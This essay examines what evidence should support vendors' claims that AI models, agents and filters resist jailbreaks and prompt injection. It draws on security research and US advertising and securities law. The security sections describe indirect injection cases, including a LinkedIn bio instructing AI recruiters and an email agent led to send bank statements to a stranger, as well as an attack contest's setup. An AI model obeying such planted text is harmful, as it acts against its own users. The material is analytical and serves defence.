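# What evidence should back a vendor's claim that an AI system resists attack

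## Claims of resistance to attack, and why they are hard to prove

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do AI agents, which browse the web, answer email or edit code on someone's behalf. Because all of them take instructions in ordinary language, an attacker can divert them from their task with a few sentences placed where the model will process them. Companies that sell models, agents and protective software therefore advertise that their products resist attack. To judge these claims, a reader needs to know enough computer security to understand what a test can establish, and enough advertising law to understand what evidence the seller needed before making the claim.

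### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to get it to do what its developer meant it to refuse. Suppose a company sells a homework tutor that should give hints but never the full solution, and a pupil finds a wording that makes it write out the whole answer. The pupil is happy with the result, but it harms the company and perhaps the teacher who marks the work. In more serious cases, the victims are people harmed by what the user does with dangerous output. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes jailbreaks among attacks that the system's main user carries out, typically to misuse the model.

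Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. NIST defines the direct form as one in which users add their own instructions to the application designer's instructions, which should take precedence. For example, a customer might get a shoe shop's AI assistant, set up to discuss orders, to write limericks instead, and the shop would pay for the usage.

In the indirect form, a third party plants text in material that the system reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the system act against its user's wishes. Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio to force recruitment spam* describes a harmless case. A software developer, tired of automated messages from recruiters, added a note to their LinkedIn profile telling any AI that scanned it to address them as "My Lord" and write in Old English. At least one recruiter's software followed the instructions and sent a pitch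 for a company that fights financial crime, written in something like Old English.

The recruiter was tricked through their own tool, and NIST notes that in many cases the person harmed by an indirect injection is the system's own user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives more serious examples. In one, an agent recommends a worse apartment to a flat hunter because of text in the listing. In another, an email agent sends its user's bank statements to a stranger. When OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, write "prompt injection" without an adjective, they both mean the indirect kind.

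People use "prompt injection" to mean different things. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term, complained that people keep saying it when they mean jailbreaking. In the definitions reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, he limits prompt injection to attacks on applications that join a developer's trusted text to untrusted text, and jailbreaking to attacks on the model's own safety filters. But OWASP and MITRE, whose catalogues of threats are widely used by security teams, classify jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. Pillar Security, a vendor in this market, says some product pages promise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which of these attacks they cover. A buyer worried about stolen email could easily pay for a product that its maker tested only for preventing rude chatbot output.

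### The sellers and what they promise

Model developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, can train their models to ignore planted instructions. Makers of agent products build a model into a browser, a coding tool or an email assistant. Each setting where someone can attack the model is called a surface, and good results on one surface do not automatically carry over to another. Sellers of add-on filters supply only software that scans what goes into the model or what comes out. A company may belong to more than one of these groups. OpenAI, for example, sells access to its models and also makes Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent.

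The kind of seller matters because each controls a different part of the system. A filter company does not know which model its customer will put behind the filter. An agent maker that rents its model from a developer may find that the developer has replaced that model with a new version. Even within one company, the parts need separate tests. Anthropic, for example, publishes results both for its models alone and for the same models with safeguards, which are protections added around a model, such as a filter on what it reads or a block on what it may do.

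Four invented claims cover most of what a seller might want to say:

- absolute: "cannot be jailbroken"
- measured: "blocks 99% of prompt injections"
- comparative: "harder to attack than any rival"
- general: "built with industry-leading protection"

The large developers tend to be more cautious than this, at least in their technical writing. Anthropic, for example, concedes in its own announcement that no browser agent is immune. Sellers of add-on products seem less cautious. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C advises readers to beware of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

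### An opponent who picks the conditions

A laptop maker can test a claim of ten hours of battery life by running the battery down under set conditions and timing it. The buyer's conditions will differ somewhat from the laboratory's, but nobody chooses them in order to drain the battery. An attacker, however, looks for the conditions that the tester left out. Most product tests measure average performance under typical conditions, which is weak evidence of performance under attack.

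This problem is worse for language models than for ordinary software. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by marking the visitor's text as data, which the database engine will then never execute. A language model cannot enforce this separation, because it receives the developer's instructions and the untrusted material as a single run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train a model to favour instructions from the right source, or flag the untrusted part, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a full remedy and that designers should aim to reduce its likelihood and impact.

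The same post notes that there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. This means there is no total number of possible attacks against which to measure a claim like "blocks 99% of prompt injections". The figure can only be a share of the attacks that somebody chose to try.

How many failures a buyer can accept depends on the harm a successful attack could do. Willison, commenting in 2025 on published test scores, wrote that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade". This is too harsh as a general rule, since a single success may only make a shop's chatbot write a limerick, though it may also lose a customer their savings. But it holds wherever the agent has access to something valuable, because an attacker who fails ninety-nine times has usually lost only a little effort, and the hundredth attempt can empty a user's inbox.

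Evidence of resistance can also go out of date. NIST warns that an evaluation measures a model's weaknesses at one moment, and that the result may change when someone develops a new attack, when the developer trains the model further or when the model becomes more capable. It adds that new defences often look very powerful until they face a type of attack their designers had not foreseen. Battery life also declines, but along a curve that the maker can measure. Security can go from excellent to poor in an afternoon, with no change in the product, if somebody publishes a new method of attack.

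A lack of past incidents doesn't prove much either. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection to any significant extent, but that it expected them to put considerable time and resources into it. A product that went unharmed during that period may have been resistant to attack, or it may not have been attacked.

### Herley's asymmetry

Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that no amount of observation can prove a system secure, in the sense that it will avoid bad outcomes. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure. If no attack has succeeded so far, the system may be secure, or the successful attack may not have happened yet. Waiting longer doesn't settle the question, because an attack could always succeed later. Herley mentions that he used a password of six lowercase letters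 at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which does not show that the password is secure.

Observation can show that a system is insecure, but never that it is secure. This implies less than the paper's title suggests. The claim that a protective measure X is *necessary* for security is unfalsifiable, because refuting it would require showing that some system without X is secure. One successful attack on a system that has X would, however, refute the claim that X is *sufficient* for security.

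A vendor who says a system "cannot be jailbroken" is claiming that its defenses are sufficient. One successful jailbreak by any user would disprove this, but the vendor cannot verify it by testing, however long the testing goes on. A filter company might instead claim that "without our filter, your agent is not secure." Nothing that happens to customers without the filter could disprove that claim. If an attacker gets in, the company was right, and if no attacker gets in, it can say that a break-in is only a matter of time.

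Claims of improvement, including the comparative claim, have a similar weakness. If customers with a product demonstrably suffer less harm than customers without it, Herley accepts the claim as established. But if the two groups fare alike, a seller can always explain the result away, often reasonably. The product may be a second line of defence that matters only when the first one fails. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats, for example, have the same voyage until a ship sinks. Attackers may also have had an easier way in and left this one alone. Or the harm may be too rare to measure. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, Herley estimates, detecting a difference would likely require observing millions of users for several years. Such a comparison is poor support for the claim "harder to attack than any rival", because no result could count against it.

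As for "industry-leading protection", Herley's remark about vague wording disposes of it as a testable statement. Where the terms are vague, nobody can be sure what evidence would refute them. (Courts have their own name for praise of this sort, puffery.)

The argument assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs, and this assumption fits AI systems badly. An agent can carry out a planted instruction and then give its user a normal answer, so the user sees nothing to complain about. Sometimes people also examine the same output and disagree about whether an attack succeeded. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company then disabled both models for all customers. Anthropic understood the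 reason to be a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. In a statement reproduced by Willison, the company called this "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and maintained that other public models offered the same capability. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown the government's report, told *The Atlantic* that the model was just working as intended. Even the falsifiable claim cannot be cleanly tested when the parties disagree about whether a jailbreak took place.

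### Claims with a stated attacker

According to Herley, a seller can make an untestable claim testable by stating the conditions under which the product should make an observable difference, and therefore what result would prove the claim wrong. The conditions have to be firm. "Against a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because the seller can always decide afterwards whether the attacker was motivated enough.

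The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers much the same advice about protections against misuse. Developers should state what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they are meant to stop, and what assumptions they are making. They should then gather evidence, and repeat the assessment as new jailbreaks appear.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest that set out what the attacker could do. Participants attacked agents that were using tools, coding or operating a computer screen. The attacker controlled a fixed portion of one outside source, such as a single email, saw the conversation so far, knew which harmful action to aim for and got one turn from the agent. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and at least some attacks succeeded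 against every model. Because real attackers would usually know less, the researchers describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn.

That description seems too generous. The contest gave attackers more information than they would have in practice, but it could not give them more skill or patience. NIST cautions that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck could exploit. The contest's findings are therefore limited to these models, these attackers and these 41 scenarios. They are still much more informative than the bare claim "blocks 99% of prompt injections", because another team could repeat the exercise and get a different answer.

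Cryptographers have argued over such claims for much longer. When NIST was choosing a new encryption standard in the late 1990s, one candidate, DFC, had a mathematical proof of security against certain attacks. According to the *Status Report on the First Round* of that competition, critics then applied attacks from outside the proof's model to a reduced version of the cipher, and DFC's submitters acknowledged that provable security "is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability". Many authors never state which attacks their claims cover. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy*, an audit of published research, examined 24 security claims in 12 studies of schemes that derive secret keys from biological material. It found 14 unsupported, 10 partly supported and none fully supported. One recurrent reason was that a study did not describe the attacker.

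A carefully limited claim can also mislead. A buyer may conclude that a product resists attack in general when the seller has tested only one type of attacker on one attack surface. In the United States, such misunderstandings are a matter for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) treats a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choice of a product or what they do with it.

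## When a security claim is a statement of fact and when it is puffery

Under the FTC's definition of deception, a seller can defend an advertisement without proving it true, by arguing that it never made the disputed claim or that no sensible buyer would have acted on it. The best-known defence of this kind is puffery, which is praise too vague or exaggerated for a reasonable buyer to rely on. Whether it succeeds depends largely on how the regulator or court reads the advertisement.

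### How the FTC reads an advertisement

An express claim is easy to interpret because it is stated directly. An implied claim is one that buyers infer, so the FTC looks for it in the whole advertisement, including which phrases appear next to each other. For example, Listerine's label had "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" immediately before a line about colds and sore throats. The FTC found that this placement led buyers to think the mouthwash could prevent or cure colds.

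An advertisement's net impression is what a reasonable buyer takes from the whole of it, including the fine print. Advertisements for Anacin, a painkiller, generally did not contain the word "established", but the FTC found that many of them gave the impression that the product had been proven superior. A filter company could create a similar impression by printing a well-known laboratory's logo beside the words "stops prompt injection", even if the laboratory had only measured the filter's speed.

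When reasonable buyers read a claim in different ways and one of the readings is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The FTC treats a practice as deceptive even if it misleads only "a significant minority of reasonable consumers". Sellers are not liable for foolish readings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But "prompt injection protection" has no settled meaning even among specialists, so a vendor whose filter catches only one kind of attack cannot safely assume that every buyer will read the phrase that narrowly.

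The reasonable buyer is a member of the seller's intended audience. The FTC would judge a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. Much security software is sold to corporate security chiefs, who know that no filter stops everything and may not take the word "unbreakable" literally. They also know that an attack success rate is a measured quantity, so they will assume that somebody measured it. Expertise therefore makes some boasts harmless, but it gives technical phrases a more exact meaning. Consumers who see "unbreakable" on a browser's download page may well believe it.

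Finally, the claim must be material. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it usually presumes the same of claims about a product's safety, effectiveness or purpose, though a seller may rebut the presumption with evidence. In a case about Fedders air conditioners, the judge called a promise of cooling on extra hot, humid days "extremely material", because cooling is what an air conditioner is for. By that reasoning, a claim that a filter stops attacks is material, because the filter has no other use.

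A security claim is less obviously material to the choice of a general assistant, since people choose one for many reasons. But a claim can also be material because it affects how buyers use a product they already own. For example, someone may let an email agent read their bank correspondence only if they believe it resists prompt injection.

### The test for puffery

The FTC generally leaves alone exaggerations that ordinary buyers do not take seriously. It once described puffing as the kind of advertising theme that neither the agency nor the buyer would expect to be documented. But it rejected one company's argument that calling its television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery. The FTC accepted that people use "miracle" loosely, but found that, alongside the company's other exaggerated claims, the phrase gave buyers more reason to think the antenna was superior.

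Courts have developed the test mainly in lawsuits under the Lanham Act, a federal statute that lets a company sue a competitor for false advertising. They ask whether the statement is specific and measurable enough to prove false, and whether a reasonable buyer would rely on it. *Pizza Hut, Inc. v. Papa John's International, Inc.* (Jolly, 2000) describes puffery as either a boast so exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would be justified in relying on it, or a general claim of superiority so vague that it can only be an opinion. It also quotes a legal treatise that defines puffery as a seller's freedom to lie as long as he "says nothing specific".

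A security claim can be exaggerated or vague without being both. "Cannot be jailbroken" is exaggerated but quite specific, and "industry-leading protection" is vague but not especially exaggerated.

Calling a claim an opinion does not always protect the seller. According to the FTC, an opinion is still actionable if the seller does not honestly hold it, or if buyers reasonably take it as implying a fact. It generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact, because buyers are entitled to rely on experts. A security company that writes "in our view, this is the safest agent available" is presenting itself as an expert.

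If a statement is factual, a court hearing a Lanham Act case next asks how it is false. *BeebeTMLaw 5.0 False Advertising Chapter* (Beebe, 2019) distinguishes claims that are literally false, false by necessary implication, or merely misleading. Troutman's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026), which discusses claims about AI, explains that a court will presume a literally false claim deceived buyers, but a competitor challenging an ambiguous claim typically needs a consumer survey or similar evidence. That evidence is expensive, and the FTC does not generally need it. Ambiguous wording therefore helps a seller sued by a competitor but may hurt the same seller before the FTC, which can act on any reasonable reading that is false.

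### How a pizza slogan became a factual claim

Papa John's adopted the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." in 1995 and spent more than $300 million building goodwill around it. In later advertisements, it said that it made its sauce from fresh-packed tomatoes while competitors used remanufactured paste, and that it made its dough with filtered water while the "biggest chain" used tap water. The slogan appeared at or near the end of each advertisement.

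Pizza Hut sued. It conceded that it used paste and tap water, as the advertisements said, but argued that the differences in ingredients did not make a better pizza. An expert testified that consumers said they preferred fresh dough to frozen but could not tell the two apart in taste tests. A jury found the slogan and the sauce and dough advertisements misleading. The trial judge then banned the slogan and awarded Pizza Hut $467,619.75 for the cost of corrective advertising.

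Jeffrey Edelstein, a lawyer for Papa John's, told The Christian Science Monitor (*Tall-claims court*) that other clients were calling him because of the verdict to ask whether their slogans were safe. He thought they had little to worry about, but admitted he had told Papa John's the same thing.

On appeal, Judge Jolly held that the slogan by itself was opinion, because nobody can quantify "better", especially in matters of taste. But Papa John's defined the word in its sauce and dough advertisements. A reasonable consumer would understand from them that the pizza was better because of the tomatoes, the fresh dough and the filtered water. In those advertisements, the slogan was therefore a statement of fact, and it was misleading.

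Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut failed to show that the advertisements, which were misleading but not literally false, tended to influence purchases. Its best evidence was a tracking study by Papa John's, in which 48% of respondents believed that the chain had better ingredients than other national chains. The study did not establish whether they believed this because of the advertisements or because they had eaten the pizza. The court gave no weight to Pizza Hut's evidence of what Papa John's executives had intended. The FTC, by contrast, infers that an implied claim is material if it finds that the seller meant to make it, so the same campaign might have fared worse before the FTC.

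The same reasoning applies to security. If a vendor prints "industry-leading protection" above a chart of attack success rates, the chart gives "leading" a specific meaning. The headline could then be misleading even if every bar were accurate, for example if the vendor tested its own model with every safeguard switched on and its rivals' models with none. But the chart changes the slogan's meaning only where the two appear together. Jolly counted at most 31 misleading sauce and dough advertisements among 278, and found no evidence that they had permanently changed what the slogan meant to consumers.

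### Security companies in court

SolarWinds sells network management software. In 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in software updates that thousands of its customers installed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. In July 2024 Paul Engelmayer, a federal judge in Manhattan, allowed part of the case to proceed.

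The part of the case that survived concerned a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website, which described practices such as restricting employees' access to sensitive data and enforcing password rules. The SEC had alleged in detail that the company did neither properly and that its staff knew this. SolarWinds had written the page for customers, but Engelmayer treated it as information available to investors because they could read it too. He dismissed the claims about the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts, which praised its commitment to security in terms he considered too general for a reasonable investor to rely on.

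An auditor could have checked the surviving statements without waiting for an attack, by looking at who had access to what. The dismissed statements mostly expressed an attitude. The ruling therefore gives firmer guidance on claims about a company's practices than on claims that a product will withstand attack.

The case also never went to trial. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) announced on 20 November 2025 that the agency was dropping the case with prejudice, so it cannot bring the same claims again. The agency attributed the decision to "the exercise of its discretion" and said it did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. In July, the parties had told the court that they had agreed a settlement in principle. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that their agreement to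 dismiss does not address what may have changed. No court decided whether the Security Statement was false, and no appeal court reviewed Engelmayer's distinction between fact and puffery. Other judges may follow his reasoning but don't have to.

The investor suit against CrowdStrike, another security company, is less useful for this question. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers. Shareholders sued in Texas, alleging that the company had misled them about how it tested its software. Among other statements, they cited its chief executive's description of the software as "validated, tested and certified". Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the suit in January 2026 because the shareholders had not adequately alleged an intent to defraud. Investors who sue for securities fraud must show intent or something close to it, but the FTC can find an advertisement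 deceptive without proof of intent. A company could therefore win a securities fraud case and still have made a false statement of fact. "Tested" looks like a factual word, though people can argue about how much testing it implies.

In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2023), Judges Clifton, Baker and Bumatay split two to one over when a computer security label is a statement of fact rather than an opinion. Enigma and Malwarebytes sell competing programs that remove malicious software. Enigma alleged that, starting in October 2016, Malwarebytes's program flagged Enigma's products as "malicious", "threats" and "potentially unwanted programs". The trial judge had dismissed the suit, ruling that all three labels were opinions.

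Clifton, writing for the majority, disagreed about "malicious" and "threat". A reasonable user would take these labels to identify malware, and whether a program is malware is largely a question of fact, at least when the label comes from a company whose business is identifying it. "Potentially unwanted program" was too vague to be a statement of fact. If Malwarebytes had only said that its product was better than Enigma's, that would also have been opinion.

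Bumatay, dissenting, argued that the terms refer to "a spectrum of digital features with no verifiable line" between what is a threat and what is not. He feared that security companies would hesitate to flag bad software if a court might later disagree with them. Clifton replied that malware is software written to gain unauthorised access for a nefarious purpose, and that a court can determine objectively whether a program meets that definition.

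Goldman, in *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity*, sided with the dissent and expected the trial court to dismiss the case again, but the court did not. Tushnet (2024), in *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?*, reports that Malwarebytes argued reasonable consumers would not have thought it was calling Enigma's products malware, because it had disclosed its definitions of "threat" and "malicious". The court rejected this argument in June 2024. Enigma had alleged it received hundreds of complaints from users who had seen the labels. These rulings assume Enigma's allegations are true, and Enigma would still have to prove them.

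Clifton's majority has the better argument about malware, because customers pay a security company to tell them which programs are dangerous. But the case involved a company criticising a competitor's product. Tushnet (2023), in *The fact/opinion divide*, observes that courts generally seem more willing to find a provable fact when a company criticises its rivals than when it praises itself. This makes some sense, since everybody expects a company to like its own product. Still, it is logically odd, because if "this program is a threat" is a statement of fact, "this program is safe" should be one too.

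### Whether buyers rely on vague praise

Advertising budgets cast doubt on the puffery defence's assumption that reasonable buyers ignore vague praise. Papa John's invested $300 million in a four-word slogan, presumably because it expected buyers to act on it. The FTC reasons in much the same way when it presumes that express claims are material, quoting the Supreme Court's view that a business's willingness to promote its products reflects a belief that consumers are interested. It's hard to see why this inference should hold for specific claims but not for slogans.

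Ivan Preston, a scholar of advertising, made the same objection in *The Great American Blow-Up* (1975), arguing that sellers puff because puffery works. Herbert Rotfeld and Kim Rotzoll found some experimental support in *Is Advertising Puffery Believed?* (1980), where they showed people television commercials and some viewers believed the puffs. The Papa John's jury, made up of ordinary consumers, found the slogan itself false or misleading. None of this shows how corporate buyers respond to praise of security software, and they may well be harder to impress. The 48% figure from the Papa John's study proves little, for the reason the court gave. To isolate a slogan's effect, a researcher would have to show it to some buyers and not to others, then compare what they believed and bought.

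The assumption seems weakest for products that buyers cannot judge for themselves. The FTC hesitates to bring deception cases over goods that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because a seller who lies about them loses repeat customers. Someone who buys a bad pizza, for example, knows within minutes and can order elsewhere next week. A company may sign a contract for an injection filter only once a year and may never learn that an attack got through, so it has more reason to rely on what the seller says.

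Defenders of the rule reply that without it every slogan would end up in court. The same appeal court warned in an earlier case, which Jolly quotes, that if all advertisers' statements counted as factual, "the advertising industry would have to be liquidated in short order". Jolly pointed out that Pizza Hut used the slogan "The Best Pizza Under One Roof", and that other chains advertised "Best Pizza in Town" and "Best Pizza Ever". If each could sue the others, courts would have to decide whose pizza was best. A trial over "industry-leading protection" would take even longer, because experts for each side would dispute which attacks should count.

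This is a good reason not to litigate statements that no evidence could settle, but it doesn't show that buyers ignore them. Courts could drop that doubtful assumption about buyers and keep most of the rule by saying that they cannot tell whether "better pizza" is true. They would then have less excuse for treating praise of something measurable, such as how often attacks on a product succeed, as puffery.

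The rule gives vendors a bad incentive, because a competitor can challenge a precise test result in court as a factual claim, while "industry-leading" probably isn't one. Herley objected to vague security claims because no evidence could refute them, and the law protects them for much the same reason.

### The four sample claims

"Cannot be jailbroken" is a statement of fact. It attributes an absolute property to the product, and one successful jailbreak would make the claim false. The Clifton majority treats claims about "specific or absolute characteristics" as actionable. The seller would probably argue that nobody believes in perfect security. That might persuade a court if the only audience were security specialists, but parents choosing a homework tutor lack that background.

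"Blocks 99% of prompt injections" is even more clearly factual because it contains a number. The dispute would be about what the number refers to. Many buyers will take it to mean 99% of the attacks they will face. If the vendor tested only old or easy attacks, the figure could be accurate and the net impression false. The number also implies that the vendor ran a test, and sellers must have a reasonable basis for objective claims before making them.

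A court could reasonably treat the comparative claim "harder to attack than any rival", on its own, as either fact or opinion. Both appeal courts treated a bare "better" as opinion, which supports the seller. But "harder to attack" names a particular quality, and testers can rank products on it by running the same attacks against each, as the organisers of the public contest did with 13 models. If the claim appeared beside a chart of results, a court would very likely treat it as fact.

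"Built with industry-leading protection" is puffery if it stands alone. But according to the FTC, merely offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose, so selling a filter that filtered nothing would be deceptive even if the vendor made no specific claims about it.

### Why "secure" is the hard case

"Our agent is secure" could be a statement of fact, meaning that no attack will ever succeed, that attacks rarely succeed, or that the company takes sensible precautions. It is puffery only if it is vague praise that makes none of these claims.

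The legal test doesn't settle which meaning applies, and its wording varies in a way that matters for security. In one formulation that Jolly quotes, a factual claim is one "capable of being proved false". In another, it is a claim that someone can judge true or false by empirical verification. The two are equivalent for most products but not for security, because, as Herley showed, one break-in can refute a claim of complete security but no amount of observation can verify it. A competitor who sues only has to refute the claim, which is much easier than what a seller must do if asked to prove it true.

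Whether "secure" states a fact usually depends on the words around it. "We take security seriously, and our products are secure" resembles the general praise that Engelmayer dismissed. When "secure" introduces a list of access controls, as in the SolarWinds Security Statement, it implies that the controls exist and work. "Secure against prompt injection" names a threat, which makes it more like the labels in the Enigma case. But Bumatay's objection is stronger here than it was in Enigma. Whether a program is malware is a yes-or-no question about its author's intent, while resistance to attack is a matter of degree, and specialists disagree even about what counts as a jailbreak.

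If a competitor sues, a vendor could plausibly argue that "secure" is too vague to be false. That argument is weaker before the FTC, which needs to show only that one reasonable reading of the claim is false and material. If the word appears on the screen where a user connects an agent to their email, many users will reasonably take it to mean that a stranger's message cannot make the agent act against their interests.

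## The evidence a seller must hold before making the claim

The FTC can also win a case without proving that any reading of an advertisement is false. A seller who states a fact about a product must already hold adequate evidence for it, which lawyers call substantiation. Without that evidence, the claim is unlawful even if it later turns out to be true. A company that advertises resistance to attack therefore needs both a product that resists attack and adequate evidence of that resistance on the day it publishes the claim.

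### The sunburn case

The rule comes from a dispute over Un-Burn, the drug company Pfizer's sunburn remedy. Television advertisements claimed that it "anesthetizes nerves" and "relieves pain fast". *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* (1973), a note in the *Duke Law Journal*, describes Pfizer's evidence for these claims. The company had tested Un-Burn's safety on animals and people, but before the campaign it had not tested whether the product relieved pain in people. It had injected an ingredient into guinea pigs, which is weak evidence for the effect of spreading the product on human skin. It also had records showing that doctors had used the ingredients on sunburn for at least fifty years.

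The FTC's staff argued that Pfizer needed well-controlled scientific studies. In July 1972 the agency's commissioners rejected this as a general requirement and dismissed the complaint, but they announced a rule that is still in use. An advertiser acts unfairly if it makes a positive claim without first having a reasonable basis for it, even if the claim is true. The commissioners thought the manufacturer, who makes the claim, should bear the risk that a product won't perform as advertised, rather than the buyer, who relies on the claim. They added that unsupported claims hurt honest competitors by taking their customers.

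Hobbs, who helped draft the opinion as an adviser to the FTC's chairman, recalls that it rested on the agency's little-used power over unfair practices and used costs and benefits to set how much evidence a claim needs. The FTC's (1984) policy statement on substantiation added a second justification, based on deception. An objective claim implies that the seller has a reasonable basis for it, and buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew there was none. A seller without evidence has therefore misled buyers about the evidence, even if the product works as claimed. The FTC's complaint in *Thompson Medical Co* used both ideas. It alleged that the company had no reasonable basis for its claims about Aspercreme, an arthritis cream, and had told buyers, at least by implication, that it had one.

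A seller must have the evidence before the advertisement runs. Suppose a filter company advertises "blocks 99% of prompt injections" in January and commissions its first test in March, and the filter stops 99.4% of the attacks. The company still broke the law in January. The FTC may consider the March test when deciding whether to bring a case, whether gaps in any earlier evidence mattered, and how broad an order to seek. But it will not let a company replace inadequate evidence with entirely new evidence. The FTC probably would not sue this company, though, because it concedes that suing over a claim that later evidence proves true is often inappropriate.

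Later tests did not help Pfizer much, because they compared Un-Burn with a neutral substance, while the advertisements had promised a particular level of relief. A filter company could easily make the same mistake by measuring how many attacks succeed with the filter on and off. A difference would show that the filter does something, but not that it blocks 99% of attacks.

The FTC's 1984 statement does not address what happens when good evidence becomes outdated. An advertisement that stays online is arguably a new claim to each visitor. If so, a company that had a reasonable basis for its claim may lose it when a new version of the model is released, or a new attack is published, after the company's test.

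The *Duke* note raised two objections to the rule. The first was that Congress never intended it. Senator Wheeler, who helped write the 1938 law that gave the FTC power over deceptive practices, had told the Senate that the agency could pursue statements that were demonstrably true or false, but could ordinarily do nothing about a manufacturer who honestly thought his rayon was the best in the world. Punishing a seller for a true statement seems to go further than Wheeler described. But a federal appeal court upheld the FTC's Thompson Medical decision in 1986, and this objection is now mainly of historical interest. The second objection was that an advertiser could carefully weigh all the relevant factors, only for the FTC to weigh them and reach the opposite result. This is still a problem, especially for security claims.

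### Weighing the six factors

If an advertisement doesn't indicate how much evidence lies behind it, the FTC considers six factors:

- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if the claim is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable

There is no formula for combining them. One example of how they might work is a claim that a filter for email agents "blocks 99% of prompt injections."

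This type of claim calls for strong evidence because, under the *Pfizer* opinion, more specific claims need more support. A company that says its filter "helps reduce" attacks must show some reduction. A company that says 99% needs evidence that can distinguish 99% from 95%. The FTC also requires more support for safety claims than for performance claims when a product's failure would cost the buyer only a little money. In a 1963 case about an inflatable swimming aid, it let the word "invisible" pass as too far-fetched to need attention but found "unsinkable" deceptive, and it suggested that sellers have a duty to inquire before making claims that could lead to injury. A filter's failure rarely causes physical injury, but people buy filters for protection, so the "unsinkable" finding is an unfavorable precedent for a seller who claims a system "cannot be jailbroken".

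Sellers also need evidence because buyers can't easily tell whether a filter works and have to rely on the seller. A test with one model would be weak support for a claim made to customers who use several.

The harm from a successful attack depends on what the customer connects to the agent. The seller may not know what that is, but a company selling a filter for email agents can foresee that some users will have bank statements in their inboxes. An overstated block rate also misleads buyers more than the percentages suggest. If the seller claims 99% and the filter blocks 90%, ten times as many attacks get through as the buyer was told to expect.

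The benefits of a true claim are a reason to require less evidence. A filter that stopped 99% of attacks would be worth having, and an accurate number lets buyers compare products. If the law demanded more proof than any company could afford, sellers would go back to phrases like "industry-leading protection", which don't help buyers.

A basic test runs a stored collection of attacks through a filter. It takes little time, so a seller has no excuse for skipping it. A good test requires paying skilled people to attack the product for weeks, and again after each update, which could strain a small company's budget.

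The FTC judges expert opinion by accepted norms in the field, including those of government bodies, according to Cohen Healthcare Law's *Website and Advertising FTC Compliance*, which is about dietary supplements. For AI security, the FTC would presumably give weight to NIST and the UK AI Security Institute. Both advise on how to evaluate safeguards, but neither sets a pass mark for a filter.

With a dangerous drug, the factors mostly agree. A false claim could injure people, and experts expect clinical trials, so the seller has to pay for them. With the filter, the precision of the claim and the possible harm favor demanding tests, but the cost of those tests and the value of a true claim favor less demanding ones. Experts have no agreed standard that could settle the conflict.

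The cost factor deserves less weight here than it first seems to. It exists so that expensive proof does not keep useful information from buyers, but the filter company can give buyers most of that information at almost no extra cost by reporting what it tested and how many attacks the filter stopped. The expensive part is proving that the figure holds for attacks in general, which the company chose to claim.

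### Claims about the tests themselves

The six factors do not apply when a seller indicates in an advertisement what evidence it has. "Tests prove" and "studies show" are establishment claims, which assert that a certain kind of proof exists, and the FTC expects the seller to have at least the level of proof advertised. A filter company that writes "independently tested" needs an independent party to have tested the product it is selling for the quality it is advertising. A more rigorous test by its own engineers would not be enough, nor would an outside test of an earlier version that behaved differently. The expense of testing is no excuse, because the company could have left the phrase out.

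An establishment claim can also be implied, and the seller must then have the amount and type of evidence that the advertisement leads buyers to think it has. It may be more natural to treat "blocks 99% of prompt injections" this way, because a reasonable buyer will assume that the number comes from a test large and difficult enough to justify it. The FTC could use a survey or expert testimony to find out what buyers assume. If security chiefs assume that the test included attackers who adapt to the filter, a test with a fixed list of attacks would be insufficient, even if it would have been enough under the six factors.

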